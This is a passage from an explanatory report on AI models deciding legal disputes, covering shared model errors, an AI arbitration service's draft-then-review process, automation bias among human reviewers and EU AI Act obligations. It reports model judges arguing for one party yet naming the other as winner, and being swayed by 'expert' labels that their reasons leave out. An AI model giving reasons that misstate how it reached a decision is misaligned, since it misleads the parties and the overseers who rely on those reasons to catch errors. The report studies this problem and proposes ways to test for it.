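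A model might make fewer mistakes overall than human judges, since it could read most laws correctly. But when human judges disagree, their conflicting decisions alert lawyers and appeal courts to a problem. A model that makes the same mistake every time produces no conflicting decisions to alert them. Having a second model hear the appeal would help less than it seems, because models often share errors.

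GPT-4o's apparent bias towards upholding convictions could affect every appeal it decides. The federal judges' apparent dislike of damages caps shows that people can share a bias too. A model's bias is easier to correct once found, because changing one system would fix all its future decisions. People whose cases it had already decided would still need a way to reopen them.

### Whether the reasons and the reviewer can be trusted

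Courts give reasons partly so that the loser and an appeal court can find mistakes. This works only if the reasons reflect how the judge reached the decision. Suttle and Lillis noticed that model judges occasionally argued for one party and then named the other as the winner. They do not report how often this happened.

A reader could spot that contradiction. It is harder to detect an influence that the reasons leave out, such as the "expert" labels that changed GPT-4o's choices in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Human judges also leave influences out of their reasons. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but Posner and Saran report that none of the judges mentioned it in their written reasons.

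A court can test a model for hidden influences by running the case again with the arguments in a different order, or with an irrelevant detail removed, and seeing whether the result changes. It can't do this with a human judge, who would remember the case.

The usual safeguard is to have a person review the model's decision. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Reviewers may lack real control over the system, and organisations may use them to deflect blame from it. Reviewers may also defer to the system, a tendency called *automation bias*.

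A model's draft decision comes with a full set of plausible reasons, and plausible explanations made model judges accept more wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues found that people can also be misled when a lone adviser argues for the wrong answer. Their participants were members of the public, so the size of the effect on trained arbitrators is unknown.

As a precaution, the reviewer could read the submissions and write down a provisional decision before opening the model's draft. Any later change to the decision would then be visible, and someone could check whether the draft justified it. But this would take up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

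### Arbitrators that already use a model's draft

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced that their "AI arbitrator" was available for two-party construction disputes. It handles only disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the claims must also be low in value and involve no live witnesses or complex issues. *International Arbitration* also reports that the organisation planned to extend the service to larger claims and other industries in 2026.

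AAA describes the process in four steps:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. They check that the system has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

Both parties must agree to use the system; otherwise, they get an ordinary arbitration. The law firm Troutman points out that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision.

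The attraction of letting a model decide disputes is speed and lower cost. A one-page brochure from AAA-ICDR (2025) promotes both, based on documents-only construction cases. The savings matter in small disputes. A builder who is owed $8,000 may give up a good claim if arbitration would cost $6,000. A slightly less accurate decision could be better for that builder than none.

The second step is a useful safeguard because it lets a party correct a misunderstanding before the system drafts the award. It does not help a party whose argument is accurate but poorly written. That party may be worse off in a documents-only case, because there is no hearing where an arbitrator could ask what they meant.

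The system learned from more than 1,500 real construction awards, according to Aceris Law, another law firm. This should help it follow normal practice, but it may also have learned any mistakes that arbitrators commonly make, which a reviewer from the same profession could easily miss.

To judge whether the human review works, outsiders would need to know how often arbitrators change a draft's outcome. That figure would not be enough on its own, because if arbitrators changed only 1% of outcomes, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be deferring to them. The organisation could find out which by giving arbitrators practice cases in which some drafts contain deliberate errors, and counting how many they catch.

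### The position under EU law

The EU's AI Act does not ban courts or arbitrators from using AI. It classifies a system as high-risk if a judicial authority is meant to use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration and mediation, are also high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, according to *Recital 61*. The recital also states that the final decision must remain human-driven, although recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not create duties by themselves.

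The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists systems that draft judgments or small claims decisions as examples of high-risk AI. Systems that transcribe hearings or assign cases according to judges' workload fall outside the category. A tool that proofreads a judge's text is exempt because it only improves work that a person has already done.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. They will also have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias.

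The EU has postponed these duties. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, they apply to systems for justice and dispute resolution from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private arbitration system put into service in the EU before December 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, provided its design does not change significantly.

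It is also unclear who would be responsible for compliance in arbitration. Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration* (2026) explains that draft guidelines from the Commission treat arbitral institutions as dispute resolution bodies. In July 2026, sixteen institutions, including the AAA-ICDR, objected that they only administer cases, while arbitrators decide them, and that whoever makes the decision should be responsible.

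That distinction is harder to apply to the AAA-ICDR's system, because the institution supplies the tool that drafts the award. Aceris Law considers it unsettled whether the Act covers such a system. Drafting awards closely resembles the Commission's high-risk examples, but the human arbitrator's role could affect the classification. If an arbitrator's signature were enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, the law would be relying on human review without requiring evidence that the review works.
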